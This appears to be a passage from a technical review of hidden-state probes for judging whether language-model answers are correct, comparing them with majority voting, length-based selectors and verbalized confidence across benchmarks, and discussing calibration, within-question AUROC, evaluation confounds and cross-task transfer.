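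However, a probe can have a low ECE without distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. On SimpleQA-Verified, giving every answer a score of 0.066, the average accuracy, would produce an ECE of zero. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the score and the correctness label, is a better test because it also depends on how well the scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones. The probe's Brier score on SimpleQA-Verified was 0.076, worse than the 0.061 that the constant score would get. On TriviaQA, the probe's Brier score was 0.081, far better than the 0.197 for a constant score equal to the average accuracy on that dataset.

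### Choosing among 32 samples

For the selection test, Xi and colleagues drew 32 samples per question and returned the one with the highest probe score. The table gives accuracy in percent. The single-sample figures come from the earlier test with ten samples per question.

| Generator | Benchmark | Single sample | Majority voting | Probe | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | TriviaQA | 72.9 | 77.1 | 77.8 | 87.9 |
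| | EntityQuestions | 26.7 | 30.6 | 31.5 | 44.7 |
| | NQ-open | 44.0 | 49.2 | 45.8 | 69.5 |
| | SimpleQA-Verified | 6.6 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 24.6 |
| Ministral-3-8B | TriviaQA | 66.4 | 72.8 | 71.7 | 84.4 |
| | EntityQuestions | 20.7 | 23.7 | 23.1 | 36.3 |
| | NQ-open | 37.0 | 40.5 | 40.6 | 63.1 |
| | SimpleQA-Verified | 6.1 | 7.8 | 7.2 | 26.2 |

The probe beats a single sample in every row, by 0.8 to 5.3 points, so its scores carry some information about which answer to choose. But voting beats the probe in five of the eight rows, and by half a point on average. The only large difference between the two is on NQ-open with Qwen3-14B, where the probe is 3.4 points worse. The probe is at least 10 points below the oracle in every row.

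Reading a different layer would not have changed this. Across all 40 layers of Qwen3-14B, the probe's selection accuracy on TriviaQA stayed between 74.8% and 77.8%.

The voting rule may even have been at a slight disadvantage. It counted two answers as the same only if their text matched after standardization, so different wordings of one answer, such as "NYC" and "New York City", could split the vote. The probe scores each sample separately, so it doesn't have this problem.

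These results conflict less with earlier ones than they seem to. Xi and colleagues tested selection only on factual questions, and the probe of Orgad and colleagues also gained little over voting on TriviaQA's factual questions. Its large gains were on arithmetic and pronoun questions.

### Ranking answers to the same question

To find out why the probe selected no better than voting, Xi and colleagues computed AUROC within each question whose ten samples included both correct and incorrect answers. They compared the probe with verbalized confidence and with answer frequency, which scores each sample by how many of the ten gave the same answer.

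| Generator | Benchmark | Questions with both | Pooled AUROC, probe | Within-question AUROC, probe | Within-question AUROC, answer frequency | Within-question AUROC, verbalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | TriviaQA | 266 | 0.948 | 0.743 | 0.706 | 0.639 |
| | EntityQuestions | 234 | 0.913 | 0.700 | 0.683 | 0.601 |
| | NQ-open | 361 | 0.826 | 0.587 | 0.610 | 0.558 |
| | SimpleQA-Verified | 158 | 0.705 | 0.561 | 0.512 | 0.576 |
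| | All four | 1,019 | – | 0.650 | 0.637 | 0.596 |
| Ministral-3-8B | TriviaQA | 302 | 0.919 | 0.723 | 0.773 | 0.585 |
| | EntityQuestions | 175 | 0.902 | 0.672 | 0.704 | 0.568 |
| | NQ-open | 362 | 0.816 | 0.587 | 0.630 | 0.521 |
| | SimpleQA-Verified | 173 | 0.628 | 0.555 | 0.533 | 0.487 |
| | All four | 1,012 | – | 0.637 | 0.669 | 0.544 |

The probe's within-question AUROC is lower than its pooled AUROC on every benchmark, by 0.07 to 0.24. It is still above chance, but so is the within-question AUROC of answer frequency, and choosing the most frequent answer is majority voting. A probe that ranks answers about as well as frequency does should also select about as well as majority voting.

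The results mostly fit this explanation. In five of the eight combinations of generator and benchmark, the score with the higher within-question AUROC also gave higher selection accuracy. In the other three, the two scores' selection accuracies differed by at most 0.6 points.

To beat voting, a probe has to give low scores to mistakes that the generator makes repeatedly. A separate experiment suggests that this probe often doesn't. Xi and colleagues retrained it on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and asked Qwen3-14B each test question with the options in four different orders. On questions where the most common answer was the same wrong one in all four orders, only 4% of the samples were correct, but the probe's average score was 0.67. Its average was 0.91 on questions where the most common answer was correct in all four orders.

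### Why pooled AUROC hides the problem

Bulut gives a formula that shows how a probe can have a pooled AUROC of 0.948 and a within-question AUROC of 0.743. Pick one correct and one incorrect answer at random from the whole test set. Let λ be the probability that both answer the same question. If they do, the correct one scores higher with a probability equal to the within-question AUROC. If they don't, the probability is the between-question AUROC, which covers only pairs from different questions. Adding the two cases gives

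AUROC_pooled = λ × AUROC_within + (1 − λ) × AUROC_between

The within-question AUROC here weights each question by its number of correct-incorrect pairs. In Zhou and colleagues' two-question example, 18 of the 100 pairs compared answers to the same question, so λ = 0.18. The within-question AUROC was 0.5 and the between-question AUROC was 81/82, so the pooled AUROC was 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 81/82 = 0.09 + 0.81 = 0.90.

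With only two questions, λ is unusually large. Suppose there are Q questions with k samples each, and a share p_c of the answers to question c is correct. That question has k·p_c correct and k·(1 − p_c) incorrect answers, which form k²·p_c(1 − p_c) pairs. If p is the average of p_c over all questions, the whole test set has kQp correct and kQ(1 − p) incorrect answers. Dividing the number of same-question pairs by the number of all pairs gives

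λ = Σ p_c(1 − p_c) / (Q² × p(1 − p))

The number of samples k cancels out, so drawing more samples per question doesn't increase λ. The average of p_c(1 − p_c) can't exceed p(1 − p), so λ is at most 1/Q. With 1,000 questions, at least 99.9% of the pairs compare answers to different questions.

For Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, λ is even smaller, at most 0.034%. About 7,290 of the 10,000 answers were correct and 2,710 were incorrect, which makes 19.8 million pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. Only 266 questions had both kinds of answer, and ten samples can form at most 25 such pairs, so at most 6,650 pairs lie within a question. If the probe had ranked all of those pairs incorrectly, its pooled AUROC would have been lower by less than 0.0003.

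When a test uses one sample per question, as the error-detection tests of Orgad and colleagues did, each p_c is either 0 or 1, so every term p_c(1 − p_c) is zero and so is λ. The pooled AUROC then equals the between-question AUROC and does not measure how well the probe chooses among samples.

A probe that reads only the question gives every sample for that question the same score, so its within-question AUROC is exactly 0.5. The probes in *No Answer Needed* (2025), which Bulut cites, work this way. Before a model has written anything, they predict whether it will answer correctly. A developer could use them to send hard questions to a stronger model, but not to choose among samples. The probe of Xi and colleagues also reads a token before the answer, but that token comes after the generator's reasoning, which differs from sample to sample, so the probe's scores can differ too.

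### How far difficulty alone can go

Bulut also measured how high a pooled AUROC can get from problem difficulty alone. The test used 192,315 solutions that DeepSeek-R1 had written to 91,573 problems. Each solution's score was the share of the other solutions to the same problem that were correct. For 92% of the problems there was only one other solution, so the score was 1 or 0. This score used neither the solution's text nor any hidden states, but it reached a pooled AUROC of 0.873, which is within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 that Bulut gives for published probes.

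The same score would be the worst possible selector. If four of ten solutions to a problem are correct, each correct solution has three correct ones among the other nine and scores 0.33. Each incorrect solution has four and scores 0.44. Every incorrect solution therefore outranks every correct one, and the within-question AUROC is 0. Best-of-N selection with this score would return a wrong answer whenever the samples included one.

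A pooled AUROC of 0.87 is therefore not evidence that published probes measure anything besides difficulty, though they may. Bulut recommends either comparing a probe with a baseline that uses only the question or evaluating it within questions, as Xi and colleagues did.

### Questions that a model gets right half the time

Another way to remove differences in difficulty is to choose questions that are about equally hard for the generator. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) did this in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* with two older models, Llama 2-7b and OPT-6.7b. They had each model answer TriviaQA questions ten times and kept the questions that it got right about half the time. GPT-4o mini labelled the answers. They used Azaria and Mitchell's small neural network as the probe, training it on questions from all but one of several trivia websites and testing it on the remaining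 one.

The probe's average accuracy ranged across layers from 56.2% to 59.4% for Llama 2-7b and from 55.5% to 58.3% for OPT-6.7b. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time. When Servedio and colleagues repeated the original experiment on Azaria and Mitchell's true and false statements, the same kind of probe reached 82.8% with Llama 2-7b.

Xi and colleagues cite this as evidence that hidden states are weak at picking the correct answer from a model's own samples. It supports that view only indirectly, because Servedio and colleagues had the probe label answers as true or false instead of choosing among them. They also used one cutoff for all questions, which can understate how well a probe ranks answers, as in the Volvo example. Their dataset left out the questions, so their probe probably read less context than Xi and colleagues' did.

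### Weak rankings can still improve a vote

Even a small ability to rank answers to the same question can be useful in a weighted vote. Taubenfeld and colleagues proposed measuring this ability with within-question discrimination, which is the within-question AUROC with each question weighted by its number of pairs of correct and incorrect answers and no credit for ties.

They then tested whether it predicts how much a confidence score helps a weighted vote. The last column gives the average number of samples a plain vote needed to match a weighted vote over ten.

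| Confidence score | ECE | Within-question discrimination | Samples needed by a plain vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 11.1 |
| Verbalized, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 14.4 |
| Token probability | 0.090 | 59.0% | 14.6 |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 18.6 |

Ranking the four scores by within-question discrimination gives the same order as ranking them by usefulness, while ranking them by ECE does not. With only four scores, two random orders would match one time in 24, but the result makes sense because a vote compares only answers to the same question.

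None of these scores comes from a probe on hidden states. But P(True) ranked only 62.3% of the pairs correctly, which is close to the 0.650 and 0.637 of Xi and colleagues' probe, and weighting votes by it still nearly halved the number of samples needed. With ten samples, the weighted vote was only 1.1% more accurate than the plain one in relative terms. A probe that is no better than voting when it picks one sample could therefore still be worth using to weight the votes.

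### Would training on pairs help?

The most obvious objection is that Xi and colleagues trained their probe for a task other than selecting among answers to the same question. The training set for Qwen3-14B had 9,987 samples from 10,000 questions, about one per question. A probe trained on pairs of correct and incorrect answers to the same question, as Gekhman and colleagues' was, might select better.

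Xi and colleagues report no such probe. They tried replacing the linear probe with a neural network of 256 hidden units, but trained it on the same data, and it was not consistently better. Testing pairs would have needed little extra computation, because they had already sampled 20 answers to each of 15,000 TriviaQA questions for a later experiment. Many of those questions must have had both correct and incorrect answers.

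Other studies suggest that training on pairs might help a little. The probe of Gekhman and colleagues beat voting by 1.7 points on questions from EntityQuestions, but they used different models and 1,000 samples, and did not train a probe without pairs to compare it with. In mathematics, HSRM's ranking loss raised within-question AUROC slightly, while training SWIFT on pairs made no difference to its accuracy.

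Bulut tried a related approach on solutions by a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, subtracting the average hidden state of each problem's solutions. This removes whatever the solutions share, including most of the information about difficulty. A probe trained on the remainder had a within-question AUROC of 0.490 after four tokens, 0.556 after 32, and 0.52 to 0.54 at later points up to token 512. So removing difficulty from the training data revealed only a weak signal, but 512 tokens is early in a long chain of reasoning, and a probe that reads the end of the chain can use much more information.

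A better-trained probe might therefore still beat voting on factual questions. Xi and colleagues show that a standard probe doesn't, even when its calibration and pooled AUROC are excellent.

### Training the model to state the probe's confidence

Since the probe was better at estimating confidence than at choosing answers, Xi and colleagues used it to improve the confidence that the model states. They call the method probe-guided self-distillation, or Probe-SD. It has four steps:

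1. The reasoning model writes 20 answers to each training question, with its reasoning and a stated confidence.
2. The probe scores every answer.
3. A program replaces the stated confidence with the probe's score, both after the answer and wherever it appears in the reasoning. Another language model then checks that the wording still fits the number, and one answer per question goes into the training set.
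4. The base version of the same model trains on 10,000 of these edited answers.

One question asked which UK city first became European City of Culture, in 1990. Qwen3-14B answered York with a confidence of 85, but the correct answer is Glasgow. The probe's score was 0.665, so the program lowered the confidence to 66 and kept the wrong answer. The training is meant to change only the model's confidence.

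Training on TriviaQA lowered average ECE on the other three benchmarks from 0.542 to 0.113 for Qwen3-14B and from 0.634 to 0.140 for Ministral-3-8B. Nearly all of the improvement came from the edited numbers, since the same training with the original numbers left Qwen3-14B's ECE at 0.522. The probe isn't needed after training, so the method also works for users who have access only to the model's text.

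A simpler correction worked much less well on new benchmarks. Xi and colleagues fitted a curve that converts the original model's stated confidence into a calibrated probability. This lowered the ECE to 0.013 on TriviaQA, but the average on the other three benchmarks was still 0.274. ConfTuner, which trains a model's stated confidence directly on correctness labels, did better. Its ECE on those three benchmarks was 0.125, slightly worse than Probe-SD's, but its pooled AUROC was higher (0.815 versus 0.783).

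A second version of Probe-SD gives all the answers to a question the same confidence, the average of the probe's scores for them. This discards what the probe detects about individual answers, yet it lowered the ECE further, to 0.099 for Qwen3-14B and 0.089 for Ministral-3-8B. For calibration, the differences in score between answers to the same question seem to have been mostly noise.

A version of Qwen3-14B trained on the share of each question's samples that were correct had an ECE of 0.227 on the new benchmarks, twice that of Probe-SD. Yet this share was closer to the model's true accuracy on each question than the probe's average score was. Xi and colleagues suggest that a model can more easily learn to state what its hidden states already encode, while it has to memorize the rest question by question. They consider their evidence consistent with this explanation but not proof of it.

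Probe-SD also inherits the probe's weakness at selecting answers. With 16 samples per TriviaQA question, the answer with the highest stated confidence was right 77.8% of the time, compared with 78.6% for majority voting. Weighting the votes by stated confidence reached 79.1%, but the gain of about half a point over majority voting was within the margin of error.

Zhou and colleagues used both kinds of information without training a probe. They measured how concentrated the generator's token predictions were over the course of a response. In the first part, this mostly indicated how hard the question was. The signal about whether the answer was correct was weaker and appeared mainly near the end. Their method uses the early tokens to decide how many samples to draw and the late ones to weight the votes. Across five models and three benchmarks, it was right 79.5% of the time, compared with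 78.7% for a plain vote over 256 samples, and generated 82% fewer tokens.

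## What length and formatting alone can select

Comparing answers to the same question removes differences in difficulty, but the answers can still differ in length, format and whether they finish. Hidden states reflect these differences, but a simple program can also measure them from the text. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026), a probe picked a correct answer on 34 of 39 questions, where a random choice would average 23. A selector that used only length and formatting did so on 35.

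### Avoiding unfinished answers

Kirin's generator was Ouro-RLTT, a looped language model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs each token through the same 48 layers four times. The probe is a logistic regression on hidden states from three layers in all four passes, averaged over the tokens. Kirin found that a similar probe also works on an ordinary transformer, so looping isn't essential.

The questions were synthetic logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists facts and if-then rules, and the model has to decide from these whether a given statement is true, false or undetermined. The prompt included an instruction to end with a line that starts with "FINAL ANSWER" and gives a letter. Kirin sampled four answers per question and capped each at 448 tokens. About a quarter had no final answer that the program could parse, usually because the model had run out of tokens. These counted as incorrect in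 the selection test.

Of the 59 test questions, 39 had both correct and incorrect samples. The surface-only selector used an answer's length, a ratio of lengths, whether the answer contained a final-answer line, and whether it hit the token limit. These features were enough because 34 of the 39 questions had an unparseable answer among their four samples. In 26 of those 34, every parseable answer was correct, so the selector could choose any of them.

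A rule that discards unparseable answers and picks at random from the rest would be right on all 26 of those questions. On the other eight questions with an unparseable answer, it would choose among two or three answers, some right and some wrong, so its chance of being right is between 1/3 and 2/3. On the last five, all four answers are parseable and its chance is between 1/4 and 3/4. The rule would therefore average between 30 and 35 correct picks, which accounts for most or all of the probe's lead over a random choice.

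Other selection experiments may have the same problem. Guo and colleagues cut off solutions at 1,024 tokens when they tested SWIFT, and the end-of-response marker was among the tokens with the most influence on its scores. Solutions that hit the limit lack this marker, so some of SWIFT's gain over a single sample could come from rejecting unfinished solutions. Guo and colleagues don't report how many there were. Majority voting is a safer baseline here because an answer that a program can't parse gets no vote. Kirin didn't include voting in the selection test.

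### A second pool without the shortcut

Kirin then resampled, without looking at correctness, until every question had four parseable answers. Of 110 test questions, 32 had both correct and incorrect samples. The probe picked a correct answer on 27 of these, and the surface-only selector did so on 24. A random choice would average 20.7.

So the probe detects something besides unfinished answers. But it beats the surface-only selector by only three questions, or 9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −6 to 25. If the true lead is 9 points, we would need roughly 90 mixed questions for the interval to exclude zero, and about 300 test questions to find that many.

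The probe's gain in overall accuracy also shrank. Over all the test questions, it beat a random choice by 19 points in the first pool (11 of 59 questions) and by 6 points in the second (6.3 of 110). These figures include questions whose samples are all correct or all incorrect, on which all selectors do equally well.

### Ranking two answers after 48 tokens

In another experiment, the probe read only the prompt and the first 48 tokens of each answer, before the model had stated a conclusion. All the texts were equally long at that point, so length couldn't help the probe. Kirin used 1,164 new logic puzzles and paired correct and incorrect answers to the same question. On 73 pairs from held-out questions, the probe scored the correct answer higher 74% of the time, with a 95% interval from 64% to 83%. Token log-probabilities combined with facts about the question reached 52%.

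The probe's accuracy depended on where in each text the model would later state its answer. The probe ranked 71% of all 237 pairs correctly. These include pairs from the training questions, which Kirin scored with probes that hadn't seen them. In 185 of the 237 pairs, the incorrect answer came earlier in its text than the correct answer did in its own. The probe ranked 76% of those correctly, but only 52% of the other 52 pairs.

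Cutting the texts to the same length doesn't rule out this kind of signal. *How Much is Left?* (2026) shows that a linear probe can predict from a hidden state how many tokens the model has left to write. Kirin's probe may have been partly estimating how soon the model would answer.

Early answers could be a real sign of hasty reasoning, and a selector may as well use them. But the samples in best-of-N selection are already finished, so a program can look up where each answer appears without a probe. Always choosing the later answer would have been right in 78% of the pairs, more often than the probe. Ranking pairs from their first 48 tokens didn't require hidden states either, because a classifier that used only word and character frequencies ranked 75% of the 73 held-out pairs correctly.

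On GSM8K, where correct and incorrect answers came at about the same time, the probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly, which is consistent with chance. That fits the explanation, though the model made few mistakes on GSM8K and the interval is wide, from 45% to 61%.

### HSRM compared with length and log-probability

Li and Zhu compared HSRM, which scores a solution from the hidden states at the ends of its steps, with seven simple scores. One selects the shortest solution, another the longest, and a third the one with the fewest steps. The other four are the total and average log-probability of the tokens and two measures of how spread out the generator's token predictions were. The table gives best-of-8 accuracy in percent, first for the best of the seven and then for HSRM.

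| Benchmark | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.2 / 85.6 | 92.2 / 92.6 | 94.3 / 95.0 | 95.4 / 95.8 |
| MATH-500 | 76.4 / 77.3 | 86.2 / 85.8 | 86.8 / 87.0 | 87.6 / 87.8 |
| AIME | 7.4 / 9.1 | 18.6 / 18.6 | 19.3 / 17.7 | 21.7 / 21.7 |
| OlympiadBench | 40.0 / 41.6 | 49.2 / 50.1 | 51.4 / 53.0 | 52.5 / 53.1 |

HSRM wins in 12 of the 16 settings, ties in two and loses in two. Its average lead is 0.6 points. Four of the wins are by 0.4 points or less, and on the 350 test problems from MATH-500, a lead of 0.2 points amounts to less than one problem.

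Li and Zhu gave the simple scores one advantage by picking the best of the seven for each setting after seeing the results, whereas a developer would have to choose one in advance. They conclude that HSRM isn't merely a stand-in for length or log-probability, and its consistent lead on OlympiadBench supports this. But each simple score uses only one feature. Kirin's surface-only selector combined several, and nobody has reported how such a selector compares with HSRM.

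The best simple score favoured brevity in 11 of 16 settings. In seven of these, it was the total log-probability, which falls with every extra token and so tends to favour short solutions. In the other four, it was choosing the shortest solution or the one with the fewest steps. In Kirin's pairs, however, the correct answer usually came later. A trained probe can learn whichever pattern holds in its training data, and it may fail where the pattern is different.

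### Correctness labels that depend on length

Sometimes the labels create the link between length and correctness. Kirin's first GSM8K experiment limited answers to 224 tokens. When Kirin repeated that procedure on 600 other problems, 60.6% of the answers counted as correct. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the parseable answers were correct. The original procedure had labelled 747 of the 2,400 answers wrong when they were right. A probe trained on such labels partly learns to recognize long solutions.

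Automatic grading can have a similar effect. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines ROUGE, a measure of how much an answer's wording overlaps with the reference, which many studies have used to label answers as correct. ROUGE is sensitive to length, and repeating text can change the score without changing the facts. EigenScore, which measures how consistent several samples are by comparing their hidden states, had an AUROC of 0.873 with ROUGE labels for Mistral-7B's answers to NQ-Open. Its AUROC was only 0.669 with labels from GPT-4o mini, which agreed much better with human graders. Simple statistics of answer length did about as well as several elaborate detectors.

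Better grading doesn't entirely remove the link between length and correctness. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* grades answers by exact match, which doesn't depend on length, and still finds an AUROC of 0.965 for output length alone on one benchmark. Much of that could come from differences in difficulty, since harder problems tend to need longer solutions and produce more errors.

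### Wrong examples that differ in more than correctness

A probe can also learn a shortcut from the way researchers produce its incorrect examples. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL to score image captions. In one experiment, the good example was a caption written by a person and the bad one was a model's caption of the same image. The resulting probe preferred the better response in only 36% of pairs on a benchmark, where chance is 50%. Li and colleagues conclude that it had learned to tell human authors from models, which doesn't help when a model wrote all the candidates.

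The researchers' main method edits the human caption, so both versions have the same author. For example, "Two brown horses beside a red fence" might become "two brown horses beside a blue fence". To test what such probes detect, they planted captions with a single error among a model's real captions. The probes ranked the original above its altered copy at least 93% of the time. They did not prefer the original when the edit kept the caption true, so they weren't just detecting signs of editing.

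But the same probes couldn't find the most truthful of 16 real captions. The table shows how often the selected caption mentioned an object that wasn't in the image, averaged over four combinations of generator and image set.

| Selection rule | Captions with an absent object (%) |
|---|---|
| Probe trained on human and model captions | 42.3 |
| Probe trained on edited captions (8B) | 39.7 |
| Random sample | 39.1 |
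| Greedy caption | 37.1 |
| Probe trained on the generators' own errors | 32.1 |
| Best possible choice | 7.7 |

This is partly because a planted error lowered a caption's score by only 0.3 to 1.1 standard deviations of the scores in its pool. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the highest of 16 lies about 1.8 standard deviations above the average, so a caption with an error can easily come first because of its style, length or choice of details. The planted-error test doesn't measure the influence of these features because the altered copy shares them with its original.

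The probe that did help was trained on the generators' own samples, which a program had checked for errors. It lowered the rate by 5.1 points compared with greedy captions. The same program measured the result, so the gain may not extend to other kinds of error. Although this probe was the better selector, it scored lower than a probe trained on edited captions on VL-RewardBench, a standard test of reward models (61.5% compared with 67.9%).

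Kirin reports a similar mismatch in a small test. Probes trained to rank ready-made candidates, many of them made by deliberately corrupting correct answers, picked a best candidate in about 60% of groups, where chance is 28%. On the model's own samples for 16 questions, the probes' AUROC was between 0.35 and 0.48, no better than chance.

### Controls for a selection test

These results suggest several checks for anyone who reports that a probe selects well:

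- **Compare the probe with a surface-only selector.** It should combine length, number of steps, token log-probability, and whether the answer is complete and in the required format. Researchers should fit it on the same training questions as the probe and report a confidence interval for the difference between the two.
- **Give every selector parseable candidates.** This includes the random baseline. One can resample, as Kirin did, or discard unparseable answers before any selector chooses. Neither requires knowing which answers are correct.
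- **Match lengths, and then test for length anyway.** In two-thirds of Li and colleagues' training pairs, both captions had exactly the same length. Yet the probe's scores had a correlation of −0.57 with length on the 2-billion-parameter model and +0.44 on the 8-billion-parameter one. If length never differs within a pair, it cancels out of w·(h⁺ − h⁻), where h⁺ and h⁻ are the hidden states for the good and the bad example, so those pairs give training no reason to set its weight to zero. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) instead subtracts from each number in the hidden state the part that a straight-line fit on prompt length predicts. For selection, one would do this with answer length, though it leaves any nonlinear trace of length in place.
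- **Split the data by question.** In an earlier paper, Kirin had made several training rows from each item and split the rows at random, which put near-copies of test rows in the training set and inflated the results. A second error came from always showing the better answer first in the test, so a scorer that had learned to favour the first position looked accurate.
- **Train a control probe on shuffled labels.** Kirin's ranking probes still picked a best candidate in 33% to 42% of groups after such training, compared with 28% by chance, for reasons Kirin couldn't identify. A probe's accuracy should therefore exceed that of its own shuffled control, which can be a higher bar than chance.

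## Whether a probe works on other tasks and models

Most of the results so far come from probes trained and tested on the same kind of question. Training a probe requires correctness labels, which a developer may not have for a new task, so a probe that also worked on tasks it wasn't trained on would be useful. In tests, transferred probes usually rank answers better than chance, but often no better than simple scores that need no training. A developer also can't simply move a probe to another generator.

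### A test on ten datasets

Orgad and colleagues trained their error-detecting probe on each of ten datasets and tested it on the others, with all four generators. Besides TriviaQA, Math and Winobias, the datasets included questions about film casts (Movies), questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA), film reviews to classify as positive or negative (IMDB), another pronoun task (Winogrande), and pairs of sentences where the model decides whether one follows from the other (MNLI).

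Most of the transferred probes scored above 0.5, but this advantage mostly disappeared when Orgad and colleagues subtracted the AUROC of their strongest logit score, the lowest logit among the exact answer tokens. Scores above 0.5 therefore don't establish that the probes found a general signal of correctness. The remaining advantage was mainly in transfer between tasks that need similar skills. TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Movies all require recalling facts, while Winobias, Winogrande and MNLI require common-sense reasoning. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models encode several "skill-specific" kinds of truthfulness instead of a universal one. They could not explain some of the patterns, such as why transfer between TriviaQA and Math was stronger in one direction.

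The measure they used makes transfer look better than it is:

absolute AUROC = max(AUROC, 1 − AUROC)

A probe that ranks only 30% of pairs correctly has an AUROC of 0.30 but an absolute AUROC of 0.70. Orgad and colleagues chose this measure because the signal learned from one dataset may be reversed in another. A reversed signal shows that the datasets have something in common, but best-of-N selection with such a probe would favour wrong answers, and a developer would need labels from the new task to discover the reversal. The measure also can't fall below 0.5, so even a probe with random weights would usually score slightly above that. Orgad and colleagues also picked the layer and token that worked best on the test dataset, which requires labels too. These choices all make transfer look better, so their negative result is more convincing.

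Their positive result for common-sense tasks is less convincing. For Mistral-7b-instruct, the logit score had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.77 on the three factual datasets, but only 0.53 on Winobias, 0.54 on MNLI and 0.48 on Winogrande. A transferred probe needs very little information to beat the last three scores. An absolute AUROC is never below 0.5, so it always beats the logit score on Winogrande.

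### The case for a shared truth direction

Orgad and colleagues argued against the view in *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) that a sufficiently large language model has one direction in its hidden states that represents whether a simple statement is true, whatever the topic. Marks and Tegmark used datasets of short statements about, for example, which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, or which of two numbers is larger. Probes trained on one dataset often worked on another. Changing the hidden states along the direction could also make a model treat false statements as true.

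Negated statements such as "Paris is not in France" caused trouble, because a probe trained on affirmative statements could fail on them. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) explained this in *Truth is Universal* with two directions instead of one. In simplified form, the hidden state at the end of a statement is

h = m + y·g + y·s·r

where m is the average for the topic, y is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and s is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector g is the general truth direction, while the effect of r reverses when a statement is negated.

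In affirmative statements, true and false differ along g + r, so suppose a probe uses w = g + r as its weights. In negated statements, the difference between true and false is 2(g − r), and the probe's scores differ by

w·2(g − r) = 2(‖g‖² − ‖r‖²)

If r is longer than g, this is negative, and the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones. That would count as successful transfer under an absolute AUROC. Training on both kinds of statement lets a probe find g and ignore r. Orgad and colleagues cite this work as a reason to train on more varied data.

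The two sides studied different material, so both could be right. Researchers usually make false statements by swapping in a wrong city or number, and many of these are easy to recognize. A generator's wrong answers are ones it was likely to produce, so they are probably harder to tell from correct ones. Statement sets also contain similar numbers of true and false statements on each topic, so the topic is a poor guide to the label. But with one sampled answer per question, a probe can do well by recognizing hard questions. The signs of difficulty vary by task, and may be an obscure name in trivia or a long calculation in mathematics.

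Servedio and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their probe labelled Azaria and Mitchell's statements much more accurately than it labelled Llama 2-7b's own answers. So a shared truth direction could exist for simple statements but be of little use for choosing among samples.

### Transfer results for individual methods

*Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) tested a probe on two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and MATH. Gulati and Wunder showed each of three generators its own greedy solution to a problem and asked whether the solution was correct. Their probe reads the outputs of 32 attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens, at the point where the verdict would begin. They compared the probe with the probability that the generator gives to YES, a form of P(True).

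The table lists this and other transfer results. "Same-task probe" is the same kind of probe trained on the test task. The "untrained score", which needs no training, is the better of log-probability and verbalized confidence for LiLaVe, verbalized confidence for the TriviaQA probe of Xi and colleagues, and the probability of the whole solution for ReProbe. The AUROCs are pooled across questions. The ReProbe rows instead give selection accuracy from *Reasoning with Confidence* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the ReProbe paper.

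| Probe and generator | Trained on | Tested on | Measure | Same-task probe | Transferred probe | Untrained score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiLaVe, Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | Linear equations | AUROC | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| | GSM8K | MATH | AUROC | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| | Linear equations | GSM8K | AUROC | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| | Linear equations | MATH | AUROC | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| | MATH | GSM8K | AUROC | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
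| | MATH | Linear equations | AUROC | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Verdict probe, Gemma 3 12B | MATH | GSM8K | AUROC | 0.879 | 0.808 | 0.848 |
| | GSM8K | MATH | AUROC | 0.914 | 0.808 | 0.822 |
| Verdict probe, Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | GSM8K | AUROC | 0.858 | 0.819 | 0.873 |
| | GSM8K | MATH | AUROC | 0.888 | 0.763 | 0.848 |
| Verdict probe, Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | GSM8K | AUROC | 0.813 | 0.757 | 0.697 |
| | GSM8K | MATH | AUROC | 0.865 | 0.595 | 0.696 |
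| TriviaQA probe, Qwen3-14B | TriviaQA | EntityQuestions | AUROC | – | 0.913 | 0.812 |
| | TriviaQA | NQ-open | AUROC | – | 0.826 | 0.705 |
| | TriviaQA | MATH-500 | AUROC | – | 0.864 | 0.638 |
| ReProbe (R1 labels), Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | Three planning tasks | Selection accuracy (%) | – | 16.7 | 19.0 |
| | Mathematics | Two question sets | Selection accuracy (%) | – | 92.8 | 90.1 |

LiLaVe transferred well to other datasets only when it was trained on GSM8K, although Piotrowski and colleagues describe its transfer between datasets as excellent. The versions trained on linear equations and MATH did worse on other datasets than the untrained scores, and the MATH version was close to chance on linear equations. This may be because LiLaVe reads only the last 16 tokens. The worked examples in the MATH prompt all end with "I hope it is correct", while the prompt for linear equations only asks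 the model to think step by step, so the two sets of solutions probably end differently. This can't be the whole explanation, because the GSM8K version worked on both of the other datasets.

### Two mathematics datasets, opposite results

Gulati and Wunder's probes lost between 0.04 and 0.27 in AUROC when trained on GSM8K and tested on MATH or the reverse, and the probability of YES beat the transferred probe in five of six cases. Their probes transferred worse from GSM8K to MATH than from MATH to GSM8K, while LiLaVe transferred better from GSM8K to MATH. With versions of Llama 3.1 8B as the generator, LiLaVe trained on GSM8K reached 0.84 on MATH, while the verdict probe reached only 0.595.

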